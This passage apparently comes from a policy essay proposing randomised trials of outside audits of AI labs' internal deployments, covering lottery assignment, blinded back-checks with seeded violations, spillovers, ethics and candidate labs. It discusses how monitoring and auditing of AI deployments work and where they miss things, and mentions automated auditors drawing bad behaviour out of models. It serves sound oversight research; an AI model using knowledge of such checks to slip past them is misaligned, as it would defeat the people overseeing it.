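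Somebody outside the company has to run the random assignment. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves the members of several of its assessors' teams, and a company with similar control over the assignment could steer auditors towards its best-run deployments. In one safe method, the developer publishes a hash of the finished register, and the outsider feeds a later public lottery result into a program that makes the assignment. The developer then can't alter the register unnoticed, and nobody can predict the draw. The program should draw separately within each level of risk so that the two groups start out similar.

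A lottery assigns half of the deployments to be audited. Some of those audits won't happen, and a worried manager may invite the auditors to examine a deployment in the other half. The analysis should still keep every deployment in the group the lottery assigned it to, because the deployments that switch are unlikely to be typical.

The back-checkers then examine the deployments. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar way to inspect auditors, in which a separate auditor repeats an audit with equivalent access, but in the trial the back-checkers must also examine deployments that nobody audited. Someone removes any mention of the audit from the files and adds the seeded violations only to the back-checkers' copies, so that no running system is affected. At the end, the back-checkers guess which group each deployment belonged to, and a success rate well above half would mean that the blinding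 had failed.

Blinding makes interviews difficult because employees are likely to mention that an auditor visited last month. Having fewer interviews is a loss, because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx says in the Boise State Public Radio report. The auditors can still interview people, but the back-check should rely mainly on records.

The trial would also take a lot of work. If an audit takes one person a day and a back-check half a day, auditing 400 deployments takes 400 working days, and so does back-checking 800. A team of six, the size of Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, could do either job in just over 13 weeks. Academic researchers, whom Brundage and colleagues see as a large pool of potential AI auditors, could help. But if a proper audit of a deployment takes two weeks instead of a day, a trial of this size isn't feasible for now.

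AI agents could do some of the reading, though not yet reliably. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on agents because they had so much material, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether an automated auditor called Petri found more bad behaviour when it received extra material. In some cases, giving it a codebase made it draw less bad behaviour out of the model. If the back-check uses such tools, they need identical instructions and the same kinds of background material for both groups, since a difference in either could produce a difference in s.

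Each team can correct factual errors before the group assignments are revealed. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have the right to do this. In a trial, both groups need that right, because otherwise only one could get violations removed by disputing them.

Before the lottery takes place, the contract must guarantee that the results will be published. Not all current agreements allow this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that a trial of internal deployments would involve. The trial doesn't need to reveal much, though. Its main result is four numbers (the deployments and violations in each group), plus the number of seeded violations that the back-checkers found.

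The report should give bounds beside the estimate. In the main example, it would state a ratio of 0.57 with an interval from 0.41 to 0.79, an effect of −15 points if s is 60%, and limits of −9 and −43 if s is unknown. It should also show how much the estimate depends on assuming equal detection in both groups. If detection in the audited group could be between a fifth lower and a quarter higher than in the other group, the ratio could lie between 0.46 and 0.71, or between 0.33 and 0.99 after allowing for sampling error. Because 0.99 is just below 1, the study would still find that audits help, but only barely.

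### Spillovers between teams

Spillovers can bias the ratio in either direction. If unaudited teams copied audited ones and their violations fell from 35% to 27.5%, the true ratio between the groups would be 20/27.5, or 0.73, and the trial would understate the benefit of audits. If managers instead moved engineers away from unaudited work and violations there rose to 40%, the ratio would be 0.50, and the trial would overstate the benefit.

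Assigning whole teams or departments reduces both problems, because neighbours are then mostly in the same group. It also makes the estimate less precise, as the table showed.

A more ambitious trial could also measure the spillover from audited teams to unaudited teams in the same department. It would first randomly assign each department to have either none or half of its teams audited, then pick the teams by lottery. If unaudited teams left 35% of deployments unmonitored in departments without auditors, and 30% in departments with them, the spillover would be −5 percentage points. Few developers have enough departments to estimate this well.

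Repairs to shared tools are harder to deal with. Suppose an auditor examining one deployment finds a fault in the monitoring software that every deployment uses. The developer fixes it, and violations fall to 20% in both the audited and unaudited groups. The trial would then show no effect, although the audit prevented many violations. Researchers should keep a dated list of such repairs and report them separately.

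### The ethics of leaving systems unaudited

Researchers who run a trial knowingly leave some systems without an audit that might have prevented harm. If auditors can examine only half of the deployments anyway, choosing them by lottery doesn't reduce the amount of auditing, but it changes which ones they audit. As with random inspections in Gujarat, this makes audits less effective if auditors already know which deployments are most dangerous.

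The most dangerous deployments, such as a model with access to a biology laboratory, should therefore stay out of the lottery and always get an audit. The results then won't apply to these deployments, which may be the ones that matter most. For moderately risky work, the lottery can use unequal odds, such as an 80% chance of an audit for riskier deployments and 20% for the others. The comparison remains fair as long as researchers compare audited and unaudited deployments within each level of risk.

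The unaudited group must still be protected, so the developer's ordinary monitoring continues in both groups. A back-checker who finds something dangerous records it for the study and then immediately reports it. An independent committee should review the results partway through and have the power to end the trial if one group is clearly doing much worse.

A regulator that intended to require audits of every deployment could introduce them in random order and learn from the delays that limited staff would have caused anyway. This staged roll-out may reassure people who worry that governments will use an unfinished trial as a reason to postpone regulation. It also fits the argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments needn't wait for more evidence before they require companies to document and disclose their practices, because those rules themselves produce evidence.

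### What a trial inside one company cannot measure

No feasible sample would include enough catastrophes to compare, so the trial has to count lesser violations. Even serious violations may be too rare to compare. If the back-check found 3 serious violations among 400 audited deployments and 6 among 400 unaudited ones, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from 0.13 to 2.0.

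Random assignment also can't show that the chosen violations matter. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about trials of medical AI. A trial may show that AI summaries save doctors time without showing that they are safe. Similarly, fewer unmonitored deployments would make a catastrophe less likely only if monitoring can stop one. Researchers need separate evidence for that, such as records of past incidents that monitors caught in time.

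Everyone at the company knows that auditors are there, so some teams will be more careful even with deployments in the unaudited group. Suppose 35% of the unaudited group and 20% of the audited group have a violation, but 45% of deployments would have had one if auditors had never come. The trial would measure the 15-point difference between the groups and miss the other 10 points of the reduction. Its result is useful for deciding how much auditing to buy, because it estimates the effect of covering more of the company's work, but it doesn't show how much a company without any auditors would gain by inviting them.

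A developer that agrees to a trial may also respond to audits differently from one that refuses. Running the trial at several developers would show how much the ratio varies among those that agree, but it would not cover those that refuse. Only a regulator with the power to compel participation, as Gujarat's had, could include them.

### Possible places to start

Nobody appears to have announced a trial of this kind by late November 2026. The randomised trials that AI researchers run mostly assign something else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give some people access to an AI system and compare their behaviour or performance with other people's. METR (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet, then followed their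 laboratory work for eight weeks. Such trials show that AI researchers can organise random assignment, but they assign volunteers rather than a company's own systems.

Anthropic has most of what it would need to host such a study, because METR has access there and is free to publish. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team. A second group would still need to do the back-checks, since the METR team couldn't be blind to its own audits.

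At OpenAI, the agreements are less suitable but not yet final. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the current arrangements as pilots, and Mowshowitz quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to test the company's monitors again. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, which is too short for a trial. Both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

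Transluce and OpenAI could add a small randomised comparison with little extra effort. Transluce would review a random half of OpenAI's alignment tests in detail, and a separate team would later grade all the tests without knowing which had been reviewed. The difference in grades between the two halves would estimate how much the review improved the tests. With a few dozen tests, the estimate would be rough, and it would measure the effect on test quality, not on violations.
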